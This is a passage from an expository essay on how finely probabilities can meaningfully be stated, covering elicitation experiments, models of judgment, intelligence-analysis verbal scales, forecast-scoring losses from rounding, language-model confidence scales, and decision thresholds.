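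The students described their uncertainty in two ways. In bisection, they named three values that divided the possible proportions into four equally likely parts. In "chips and bins", they distributed a fixed number of chips over a row of intervals, placing more chips where they thought the true proportion was more likely to lie. Either method yields a distribution, and its average serves as the student's probability that a randomly chosen patient will recover.

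*Supplementary material 3* gives the results for 72 students. After 25 days with a stable population of patients, the students' averages missed the ideal answer by 0.055 with bisection and 0.057 with chips and bins. After 10 days with a population that varied from day to day, they missed by 0.096 and 0.088. Neither method gave consistently higher averages. The methods differed more in how much uncertainty the students expressed, and chips and bins produced narrower distributions. Under both methods, students were too sure of themselves when the evidence was thin, with distributions a little over half the ideal width. When the evidence was good, their distributions were about four times the ideal width.

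The students also changed their minds easily. In a later experiment, they gave a distribution and then saw an invented summary of a group's answers. Of the 25 whose group agreed with them, 5 still revised their answers, moving their averages by about 0.01. Of the 24 whose group disagreed but was no more certain than they were, 13 revised, by about 0.04 on average.

With real experts, the method can affect the average too. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) asked cancer specialists what proportion of patients with spinal cord compression, a rare complication of prostate cancer treatment, would become paraplegic. Each specialist answered once by placing 20 crosses on a chart, much like chips and bins, and once by giving the lowest, highest and most likely values and then assigning probabilities to four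 intervals between them. The researchers randomized the order of the methods and put a break between them to reduce the first answer's influence on the second.

The combined average was 0.10 with the crosses and 0.14 with the intervals. When the researchers gave more weight to specialists who had done well on a test question, the averages were 0.09 and 0.19. Only six specialists completed both tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. More tellingly, all six agreed that the curves fitted to their answers represented their beliefs accurately, and saw no need to adjust them. A seventh gave up on the crosses, protesting, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!"

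*A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* reports that, in a representative Dutch sample, subjective life expectancy was about 3.5 years longer when researchers calculated it from people's stated survival probabilities than when people named an age directly.

All these variations are larger than 0.002, most of them by a factor of 20 or more:

| Variation | Size | Multiple of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
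| Range covered by an answer rounded to the nearest 5% | 0.05 | 25 |
| Range covered by an answer rounded to the nearest 10% | 0.10 | 50 |
| Typical error in one Irish weather estimate | about 0.14 | about 70 |
| Students' average error after 25 days | about 0.056 | 28 |
| Students' average error after 10 days | about 0.092 | 46 |
| Students' revisions after seeing a group that agreed | about 0.01 | 5 |
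| Specialists' averages by two methods, equal weights | 0.04 | 20 |
| Specialists' averages by two methods, unequal weights | 0.10 | 50 |

The rows measure different things. An error of 0.056 among the students could come from misremembering the patients, misjudging what they implied, or trouble expressing the result. But anyone who treats 0.601 and 0.599 as different reports has to explain why the third decimal is reliable when the second is not.

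### Judgment as a noisy count

If a person's answers vary at random around a stable belief, averaging many of them should reveal finer differences. Costello and Watts propose a model in which this is partly true. In it, a person estimates the probability of a cloudy day from the m days she remembers, each marked in memory as cloudy or not. Each time she reads a mark, there is a small probability d that she misreads it. Her estimate is the number of days she reads as cloudy, divided by m.

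Let P be the true proportion of cloudy days in her memory. She correctly counts a share 1 − d of the cloudy days, and wrongly counts a share d of the others, so on average her estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

Individual estimates vary around this average with a variance of d(1 − d)/m, which is the same for every P.

In their simulations, Costello and Watts set d to 0.25 and m to 100. Estimates then average 0.7 when the true proportion is 0.9, and 0.3 when it is 0.1. Random misreading therefore pulls estimates towards 0.5, a pattern many experiments have found. The standard deviation of a single estimate is about 0.043.

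With these settings, a single answer about each of two proportions can distinguish them only if they are far apart. The difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it would have to reach about 0.12 to stand out clearly from the noise. The misreading also halves the gap between any two proportions, so the proportions in memory would have to differ by about 0.24.

Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. A memory of 100 days can't contain a proportion of 0.601, so suppose the person remembers 1,000 days, of which 601 were cloudy and 599 were windy. Her estimates would average 0.5505 for cloudy days and 0.5495 for windy ones. An interviewer would need about 1,500 answers to each question to separate these averages by two standard errors. This assumes that the person counts afresh each time, but a real person would soon remember her last answer and repeat it.

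Even then, the interviewer could learn from the averages only that cloudy days are more common than windy ones in her memory. He could not read the proportion, 0.601, directly from them, because they settle on 0.5505. He could correct for this by working backwards from the formula, but only if he knew d very accurately. If he took d to be 0.24 instead of 0.25, he would get 0.597, which is off by twice the difference he was trying to detect.

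Some good evidence supports the model. It predicts that the biases cancel in the weather comparison described above, where two estimates count positively and two negatively, and the average difference was close to zero. In other combinations, one share of the bias should remain, which gives an estimate of d. In a second experiment with 66 students, six such combinations gave similar estimates of d for the same person, with an average correlation of 0.79. Students with a higher d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

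But the second experiment fitted less well than the first. Two combinations that should each have averaged zero came out at −3.9 and +3.8 points on the 100-point scale, and they averaged almost exactly zero only when Costello and Watts pooled them. People's answers also varied about three times as much as they would if people drew on memories of 100 days with d at 0.25. People may consult fewer memories, or, as Costello and Watts allow, there may be other sources of noise.

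Nilsson and colleagues found that averaging each person's two answers made conjunction fallacies more common. Costello and Watts attribute this to rounding, which produces ties that averaging can break. Someone who answers 60% for both an event and a combination that includes it commits no fallacy. Averaging that person's two rounds of answers may give 65% for the event and 60% for the combination, or it may give 60% for the event and 65% for the combination, which is a fallacy. The averages make finer distinctions than the individual answers, but some of the new distinctions are wrong. When Costello and Watts simulated the experiment, the rate of conjunction fallacies rose from 16% in individual answers to 19% in averages.

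### Judgment in a limited number of steps

Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, propose a stricter limit, suggesting that the brain sorts probabilities into a small number of categories and treats all probabilities within a category alike. They measure the number of categories in bits, where n bits give 2ⁿ categories, so 4 bits give 16.

Tee and Taylor tested this by having 87 people gamble on roulette wheels that were partly gold. In each trial, a participant chose between a single wheel and a set of two or three wheels, and won if every wheel in the chosen option stopped on gold. For example, two wheels that are 58% and 47% gold have a 0.27 probability of both stopping on gold. Over 50 trials for each set, a computer adjusted the single wheel until the participant chose it about as often as the set. They then fitted smooth curves and stepped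 curves to the choices, relating the true probabilities to the probabilities people seemed to perceive.

Excluding participants who repeatedly committed the conjunction fallacy left 76 sets of results. A model with 4 bits, or 16 steps, fitted best in 59 of them. Someone who rounds to tens has 11 values available and someone who rounds to fives has 21, so an estimate of 16 agrees fairly well with how people answer surveys. It is also close to the psychologist George Miller's older estimate that people can distinguish only nine or ten positions of a pointer on a line.

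Tee and Taylor tested their method on simulated gamblers. It correctly identified precisions from 2 to 5 bits but could not reliably distinguish 6 bits from 16. In 100 simulations of a gambler with 20 bits of precision, its estimates ranged from 5 to 9 bits. If real people resemble the simulated gamblers, the 4-bit result is therefore unlikely to be due to the method failing to detect very fine judgment.

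That condition is serious because the simulated gamblers followed the same family of smooth curves that Tee and Taylor fitted. If a real person's perception follows some other smooth curve, a model with steps might fit better just because it is more flexible. In the second of the three experiments, the sets used only ten different wheel settings, no two of them closer than 0.05. Tee and Taylor inferred the steps from the fit and didn't test whether people treated two almost identical wheels alike. People also had to judge the gold areas by eye, so the limit may partly be visual. People do report probabilities in finer steps than these, since 45% of the Irish weather estimates weren't multiples of 5, but this doesn't prove that they judge more finely.

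If the model is right, a person with 16 equal steps puts 0.599 and 0.601 into the same category, as Suppes's scale of four coin tosses did. These categories would reflect a limit of the person, whereas Suppes's came from the standard events he chose. Asking again would not help tell the two probabilities apart, because both would produce the same answer every time. Averaging repeated answers could help only if some noise entered before the sorting, so that a probability near the edge of a category sometimes fell into the next one.

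Averaging across different people is more promising. Tee and Taylor found that people had similar numbers of steps but in different positions. If the positions were random, about one person in 31 would have a boundary between 0.599 and 0.601. A large enough group could then distinguish the two probabilities even though few of its members could.

### What readers infer from an exact number

Readers also infer something from the number of digits. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, analyse what a listener can learn from approximate numbers. Someone who says that "between 60 and 80" people came to a party rules out 87 but doesn't indicate which number in the range is most likely. Someone who says "around 70" sets no sharp limits but suggests that numbers closer to 70 are more likely. A vague expression can therefore convey more of what a speaker knows than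 a precise range does. The model is theoretical and concerns counts, but it applies naturally to probabilities.

Speakers often use round numbers as approximations. A listener who hears that the railway has a 60% chance of opening on schedule can take it as about 60%, but can't easily treat 60.1% as approximate. Some linguists hold that an approximate number covers half a unit on either side, where the unit depends on the context. If the unit is ten points, 60% covers 55% to 65%. If it is a tenth of a point, 60.1% covers 60.05% to 60.15%. Égré and colleagues reject such fixed limits, since 26 people can still be "around 20", but they agree that the range depends on the scale people are using.

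The charge of false precision is that a number implies more knowledge than its author has. It is common in intelligence work, where analysts must often judge unique events from poor evidence. Mark Lowenthal warns in a leading intelligence textbook that numerical probabilities convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq used verbal probabilities on the grounds that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

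Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers mislead readers in this way. If they do, readers who see numbers should be more willing to act, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or be less interested in gathering more information. Participants read three fictional cases, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces, with probabilities given to some in words and to others as percentages. In the hostage case, for example, analysts thought it "very likely" (80%), "likely" (65%) or an "even chance" (50%) that the hostages were at the suspected location. Participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

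None of the three predictions held. Among 1,458 people recruited online, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points on average. Among 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, the drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. A second group of 199 officials read only the middle version of the hostage case. Their support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Participants who saw numbers were slightly more confident that they could evaluate the uncertainty, but this difference was not statistically significant.

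The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless. It's less clear that precision itself made people cautious. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% would become more cautious on seeing 65%, because the odds look worse. Support among the online participants fell most in the middle versions of the cases, as this explanation would predict if readers took "likely" to mean more than 65%.

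The experiment also compared words only with multiples of 5%, so nobody in it saw a figure like 60.1%. A reader might accept 65% as a judgment but assume 60.1% was calculated. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that analysts should avoid numbers altogether, but it doesn't address objections to figures as precise as 60.1%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. The charge that numerical probabilities are falsely precise rests partly on confusing the two. An analyst may give a probability of 0.5 both to a coin landing heads and to a claim about an unfamiliar railway, though she knows much more about the coin. She can report 0.5 for the railway claim without false precision if she adds that she has little evidence. Writing 0.601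 would be falsely precise if she would have answered 0.58 or 0.63 on another day.

Answering in numbers may also change how people judge. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (Zimmer, 2013) describes experiments from around the early 1980s in which people judged frequencies more precisely in words than in numbers. In one, 24 bank clerks predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. The 12 who answered in their own words were more accurate and more consistent than the 12 who gave percentages. They also considered things like the stability of the German government, while the others used only information that usually comes in numbers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each group had only 12 people.

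Friedman and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. Officials and online participants made 61,901 estimates in response to 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some had to use percentages and others had to choose from seven verbal phrases. People who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used phrases, especially among those who were worse at the task overall.

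The researchers had suggested beforehand how this might happen. An analyst who is nearly sure but wants to leave some room for doubt may start from 100% and come down to 95% or 90%. With words, she might choose "very likely", which under the official American guidelines covers probabilities as low as 80%. A coarse scale can thus limit the harm from overconfidence. That harm comes from numbers too close to 0 or 1, so rounding 95.2% to 95% would not reduce it. Training might reduce it. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports from a study of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

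## What rounding costs in forecast accuracy

Suppose someone believes that the railway has a 0.601 probability of opening on schedule but reports 0.599 or 0.6. We can measure the effect of misreporting by how much it raises her expected penalty under a proper scoring rule.

### The penalty for a small error

Let p be the probability of the event and q the number the forecaster reports. Under the Brier score she pays (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so her expected penalty is

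p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, so it would remain even if she reported p exactly. The second part, (p − q)², is the penalty added by reporting q instead of p. If p is 0.601 and she reports 0.599, the error adds 0.002², or 0.000004, to an unavoidable 0.2398, which raises her expected penalty by about one part in 60,000.

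The loss in accuracy is this small because it depends on the square of the error. An error of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01, and an error 50 times smaller produces a loss 2,500 times smaller. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) reports winning his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 World Cup by an average of 0.002 points per match over 64 matches. That margin is 500 times the loss from reporting 0.599 instead of 0.601, but he later concluded that he had probably been lucky.

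The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, charges the forecaster minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The expected cost of reporting q instead of p is then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which for small errors is close to (p − q)² divided by 2p(1 − p). For the railway this comes to about 0.000008.

The two rules differ more near 0 and 1. The expected Brier penalty for an error of 0.002 is the same anywhere on the scale, so reporting 0.001 for an event with a probability of 0.003 also adds 0.000004. The expected logarithmic penalty for that error is about 0.0013, more than 150 times as large as in the railway case. If the forecaster rounds 0.003 down to 0, the expected Brier penalty is only 0.000009, but the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. MacKay argues that an infinite penalty, which some people consider a defect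 of the logarithmic score, is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt.

### Rounding to steps of a given width

Suppose a forecaster replaces each of her probabilities with the midpoint of a band of width w. If her probabilities are spread evenly across each band, the rounding error is equally likely to be anything from −w/2 to w/2, and the average of its square is w²/12. If her original probabilities were calibrated, rounding raises (worsens) her average Brier score by this amount. The increase is about 0.0008 for bands 0.1 wide and about 0.000008 for bands 0.01 wide.

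If her forecasts are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, her average score before rounding is 1/6, and rounding raises it by a fraction w²/2 of that value.

| Equal bands | Width | Added Brier penalty | Increase in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000008 | 0.005% |
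| 500 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 | 0.0002% |

Going from two bands to ten saves 0.02 per forecast. Going from ten to 500 saves less than another 0.001.

Real forecasts are seldom spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many questions have nearly certain answers, and good forecasters give them probabilities close to 0 or 1, where wide bands reduce accuracy more. With two bands, a forecast of 0.99 becomes 0.75. This adds 0.0576 to the expected penalty, nearly three times the average increase in the table, because 0.99 is near the edge of its band. The expected penalty before rounding was only 0.0099, so it rises to almost seven times that. A forecast of 0.601 also becomes 0.75, but its expected penalty rises by only about 9%. With seven equal bands, the increases are 38% for 0.99 and 0.7% for 0.601.

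These calculations assume the original number was right. If it was too extreme, rounding can improve it. Suppose events a forecaster rates at 0.99 happen only 90% of the time. Her overconfidence adds 0.0081 to her mean squared error on those forecasts. Rounding to the midpoint of one of seven equal bands would change 0.99 to 0.929 and reduce the added error to 0.0008.

Keeping the third decimal can make forecasts more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.601 to one group of events and 0.599 to another group of the same size. If the events happen with exactly those frequencies, rounding both numbers to 0.6 raises her mean squared error by 0.000001. If the events in both groups happen with a frequency of 0.6, rounding lowers it by 0.000001. She would have to count outcomes to find out which is the case.

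### How many events it takes to notice

She would have to count a great many. Take a series of independent events that all have the same probability, and suppose a statistician wants to know whether it is 0.601 or 0.599. By the usual standards, he accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists. For this the gap has to be 2.80 standard errors wide (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). With n events the standard error is the square root of 0.24/n, so

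n = 2.80² × 0.24 / 0.002² ≈ 470,000.

At one event a day, this would take almost 1,300 years. This calculation also treats 0.599 as a fixed value. To learn whether events she rates at 0.601 happen more often than events she rates at 0.599, a forecaster has to estimate both frequencies, which takes about 940,000 events of each kind.

Wider gaps between frequencies take far fewer events to detect. Telling a frequency of 0.61 from 0.60 takes about 19,000 events, telling 0.65 from 0.60 takes about 740, and telling 0.70 from 0.60 takes about 180.

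Comparing the scores of two forecasters is no quicker. If one always says 0.601 and the other always says 0.599, the first gets the better score whenever more than 60% of the events happen. Over 1,000 events with a true probability of 0.601, the first wins about 51% of the time, the second wins about 46%, and they tie otherwise. Luck matters even when the errors are large. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, someone who says 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows it. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

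### Verbal scales and Lowenthal's objection

Many organizations use bands far wider than these. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They agreed that its chance of success was about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

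American intelligence agencies went on using words. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst, recalls in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that there was "a real injunction" against using numbers to explain probability. Dhami (2018) gives some of the reasons in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. People find words easier and more natural, and words let them show that they are unsure of the judgment itself. Canadian analysts also said they found it hard to calculate a number when they were uncertain because they lacked knowledge.

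US intelligence agencies have tried to standardize the words they use for probabilities. In 2015, the Director of National Intelligence issued a scale that gives a range of probabilities for each of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". For example, "even chance" covers 45% to 55%, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the agencies, has used a similar scale with seven equal bands.

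Analysts are often less precise than these scales allow. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election included a seven-band scale, but its main judgments used levels of confidence instead of the scale's phrases. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Confidence is different from probability, so a reader given only a confidence level has to guess the probability from it. In other reports, analysts write only "we judge" or "we assess", and readers learn little more than that the analysts consider something more likely than not.

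Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook warns against the false precision of numbers, defended coarse language by asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He answered that the analyst is really relying on gut feeling. Others still favor coarse language. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes cutting the seven categories to four, arguing that four are easier to use and that demanding exactness tends to make judgments less accurate.

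Lowenthal's objection can be tested with data. If an analyst's 0.6 and 0.7 express the same knowledge with different amounts of conviction, replacing both with 0.65 should not reduce forecast accuracy.

### The test on 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community's research arm. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date or Chinese economic growth above a certain rate. Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, made by 1,832 people who each made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Most were American men, and more than half had some postgraduate education.

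The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour's training in topics such as base rates and cognitive biases. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters". As a group, they continued to do better than the others in later years.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. With three bands, every forecast above two thirds became 0.833. They used two bands to represent phrases like "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official verbal scales. They then compared each group's average Brier score on each question before and after this rounding. If the average on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, they recorded a loss of 25%. Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so the researchers treated each question as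 one observation, which reduced the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions.

The table gives mean losses over the questions, with medians in brackets.

| Group | Original score | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
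| Trained teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Nearly all of these losses were statistically significant. Untrained individuals' mean losses were close to those of a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly across the range. Such a forecaster would lose 12.5% with two bands, 5.6% with three and 1.0% with seven. The better groups lost more, and superforecasters lost the most by far.

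The placement of the bands mattered as well as their number. Superforecasters lost 40.4% on average with seven equal bands but only 6.1% with the seven official ones, which are narrow at the ends. The top official band runs from 0.95 and has a midpoint of 0.97, so it changes a forecast of 0.99 by only 0.02. The top equal band starts at 0.857 and changes the same forecast by 0.061, at about nine times the cost. (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, print 10.4% where the original article has 40.4%. The higher figure fits the losses in the separate bands better.)

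We can answer Lowenthal directly from those separate losses, because 0.6 and 0.7 fall in the same equal-width band, from 0.57 to 0.71. Rounding the forecasts in that band to its midpoint worsened scores by an average of 2.3% for forecasters as a whole and 7.0% for superforecasters. The medians were 2.2% and 4.1%. So the differences between forecasts within the band contained information about what would happen, and were worth reporting even if they came from gut feeling.

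At the ends of the scale, the effect of coarsening depended on who was forecasting. Coarsening forecasts in the top and bottom bands reduced superforecasters' accuracy by 85.8% on average. For forecasters as a whole, the mean loss was 3.4%, but the median was a gain of 0.5%. Under the logarithmic score, coarsening improved both the mean and the median for these extreme forecasts, with a median gain of 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident, and coarsening reduced the penalty for it.

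Rounding reduced accuracy on harder questions as well as easy ones. The researchers separated out forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of a question's closing, and divided the rest into three groups by how far ahead people were forecasting. The results were broadly similar across all the groups. A question's region and topic also did little to predict how much precision was useful.

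### Six bands, eleven bands

For each question, Friedman and colleagues also tried increasing numbers of equal bands and recorded the smallest number at which a test of the median no longer detected a loss in accuracy. This threshold averaged 6.1 bands over 375 questions, and was above seven for 42% of them.

They calculated a threshold for each person in the same way. Superforecasters' thresholds averaged 11.3 bands, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Ordinary forecasters had much lower thresholds. In one regression, a man of average age and accuracy who never became a superforecaster had a threshold of about 3.6 bands, fewer than the four categories the former analyst proposed.

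Accuracy strongly predicted a person's threshold, with a Brier score better by one standard deviation associated with 1.6 to 1.8 more bands. Thresholds were also higher among people who answered more questions, had received the training (by about 0.65 of a band) or worked in teams (by 0.4 to 0.5). People who revised their forecasts more often also tended to have higher thresholds, but this result was not significant in every version of the analysis. Education, numeracy, abstract reasoning and three measures of thinking style predicted almost nothing after controlling for accuracy. The researchers take this as good news for employers, who can train analysts more easily than they can replace them.

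How finely people wrote their numbers also failed to predict the threshold. Some participants often gave forecasts that weren't multiples of 0.10. After controlling for accuracy and effort, the researchers found that rounding hurt these participants' forecasts no more than other people's, so writing 0.63 instead of 0.6 is not by itself a sign of finer judgment.

Even with 11.3 bands, each band is about 0.09 wide, or 44 times the gap between 0.599 and 0.601 in the railway example. With 11 equal bands, both numbers fall between 0.545 and 0.636, while 0.7 falls in the next band up. The test therefore gives good reason to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, but not 0.601 from 0.599.

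It could not have done so in any case, because forecasters gave their probabilities only to the second decimal, according to *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which uses data from the same project. Of all the forecasts, 49% were multiples of 0.10 and 25% were other multiples of 0.05. Mellers and colleagues found that each person used an average of 22 different values in the second year of the tournament and 30 in each of the third and fourth years.

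### How much the losses prove

Percentage losses such as 562% are large partly because the original scores were small. If a forecaster says 0.99 and the event happens, her Brier score is 0.0001. Changing the forecast to 0.75 makes the score 0.0625, which is 625 times as large but still far better than the 0.25 she would get for saying 0.5.

The groups' losses differ less in absolute terms than in percentage terms. With two bands, the median loss was 141.7% for superforecasters and 9.9% for untrained individuals, a ratio of 14 to 1. Multiplying these percentages by the groups' median scores of 0.032 and 0.162 gives absolute losses of roughly 0.045 and 0.016, a ratio of about 3 to 1.

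Averaging percentages can also mislead. If coarsening changes the score on one question from 0.01 to 0.03 (+200%) and on another from 0.30 to 0.28 (about −7%), the average loss is 97%, even though the average score is unchanged. The medians are less sensitive to this, and for superforecasters they are a much better guide than the means, but they still show a loss under every scale.

Another problem is that the researchers imposed the bands afterwards, so nobody in the tournament chose between seven phrases. They did this because a phrase like "high confidence" can't be scored when no one can tell whether the analyst means 70% or 90%. They treated each phrase as the midpoint of its range. Two of the researchers, Friedman and Zeckhauser, defend the general idea in another article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They argue that a range of probabilities can always be reduced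 to a single number, which is clearer. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in 2011, officials heard estimates from 30% to 95% that he was there, and President Obama found the discussion confusing.

Real readers may interpret a phrase more or less accurately than the midpoint of its band. A reader who knows that an analyst's "almost certain" events nearly always happen can read the phrase as 0.98. To allow for something like this, the researchers repeated their analysis with the average of the actual forecasts in each band instead of the midpoint, and the findings held. A reader who knows less may do much worse than the midpoint, as Kennedy did with "a fair chance", and would then lose more accuracy from the words than from rounding.

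Forecasters might also have made different judgments if they had only had phrases to choose from, and rounding their percentages afterward can't show what they would have said. In the experiment with 61,901 estimates, people who answered in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning people to different scales before they answer.

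The thresholds need the most caution because they mark the point at which the test stopped detecting a loss, which depends on the amount of data. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1, a one-sided test of her average score at the 5% level would need about 6,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from rounding to 11 equal bands. With bands 0.01 wide, it would need about 500,000. The tournament had 380 questions. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss why people who answered more questions had higher thresholds. Practice may have improved their judgment, or having more forecasts may only have made small losses easier to detect. A threshold of six or 11 bands is therefore not evidence that finer distinctions carry no information.

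Superforecasters probably reached 11.3 bands with so few questions because many of their forecasts were close to 0 or 1. With seven equal bands, they lost 85.8% on average in the end bands but only 1.8% in the middle one. Their high threshold may therefore come more from needing to say 0.99 instead of 0.93 than from being able to tell 0.56 from 0.62. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 partly avoids this problem because it leaves 0 and 1 available, and Mellers and colleagues report that it also made superforecasters' predictions significantly less accurate. These results suggest that the best forecasters can use steps smaller than a tenth somewhere on the scale, though not necessarily around 0.6.

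### Setting the scale before the answer

Experimenters have begun to assign response scales in advance to language models, which can answer thousands of questions on any scale. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems whose correct probability follows from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Coarser response scales increased the models' errors. They also made the answers much less likely to match percentages used as cues, so a coarse scale may seem to prevent copying while making the answers less accurate. Because the correct probability is known, such experiments can measure error directly, without needing hundreds of thousands of events to average out luck.

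Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that a finer scale can also be worse. They had seven language models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. On the 0–100 scale, the six main models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, much like the human forecasters in the tournament, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings.

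Dai and Wang measured how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what its performance on the questions would allow. A score of 1 means the confidence separated them as well as that performance allows. All seven models scored highest on the scale from 0 to 20 and lowest on the scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.84 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale.

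This is evidence that 21 steps can work better than either six or 101, at least for these models. But it concerns confidence in answers, not forecasts of events. The measure is also coarse, because it counts each report only as above or below a cut-off, which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. Reliably distinguishing 0.60 from 0.65 would therefore not improve a model's score.

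## When a small difference in probability changes a decision

Most people want a probability to help them make a decision, and decision analysts argue that a difference of 0.002 will seldom matter for this purpose. The choice between two options depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold at which both have the same expected value. That threshold is unlikely to lie between two probabilities as close as 0.599 and 0.601. If it does, the two options are nearly equal in expected value, so picking the wrong one loses little.

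### Where the better choice changes

Suppose a café owner must decide now whether to rent premises beside the new railway station. If the line opens on schedule, signing the lease will leave her £40,000 better off than not signing. If it opens late, signing will leave her £60,000 worse off. If p is the probability that the line opens on schedule, the expected advantage of signing is 40,000p − 60,000(1 − p) pounds, which is zero when p is 0.6. She should sign only if p is above 0.6, so a change from 0.599 to 0.601 changes her decision, while a change from 0.1 to 0.599 or from 0.601 to 0.9 does not.

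More generally, let G be the amount by which option A beats option B if the event happens, and L the amount by which B beats A if it does not. The expected advantage of A is pG − (1 − p)L, so the threshold probability is

p* = L / (G + L).

Only the ratio of L to G affects the threshold. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions under uncertainty* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the example of a couple who must choose months ahead between an outdoor and an indoor wedding. If being caught outdoors in the rain would be four times as bad as being indoors on a fine day, they should book the indoor venue whenever the probability of rain is above 1/5. The threshold is the same whether they care about the venue a lot or a little.

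How much they care does affect the cost of a mistake. The expected advantage of A can also be written as (G + L)(p − p*), so someone who chooses the wrong option loses, in expectation,

(G + L) × |p − p*|.

Here p is the probability the person ought to have used. For the café owner, G + L is £100,000. If she ought to use 0.601 but uses 0.599, she turns down a lease with an expected gain of £100. That is small compared with the £40,000 or £60,000 that depends on when the line opens.

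Most decisions would not expose her mistake at all. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it would fall between 0.599 and 0.601 once in 500 decisions. When it did, the average loss would be 0.001 of G + L. Over all 500 decisions, the error would therefore cost an average of 0.000002 of G + L, or 20p per decision if they were all as large as the café owner's. (This fraction is half the extra Brier penalty for the same error.)

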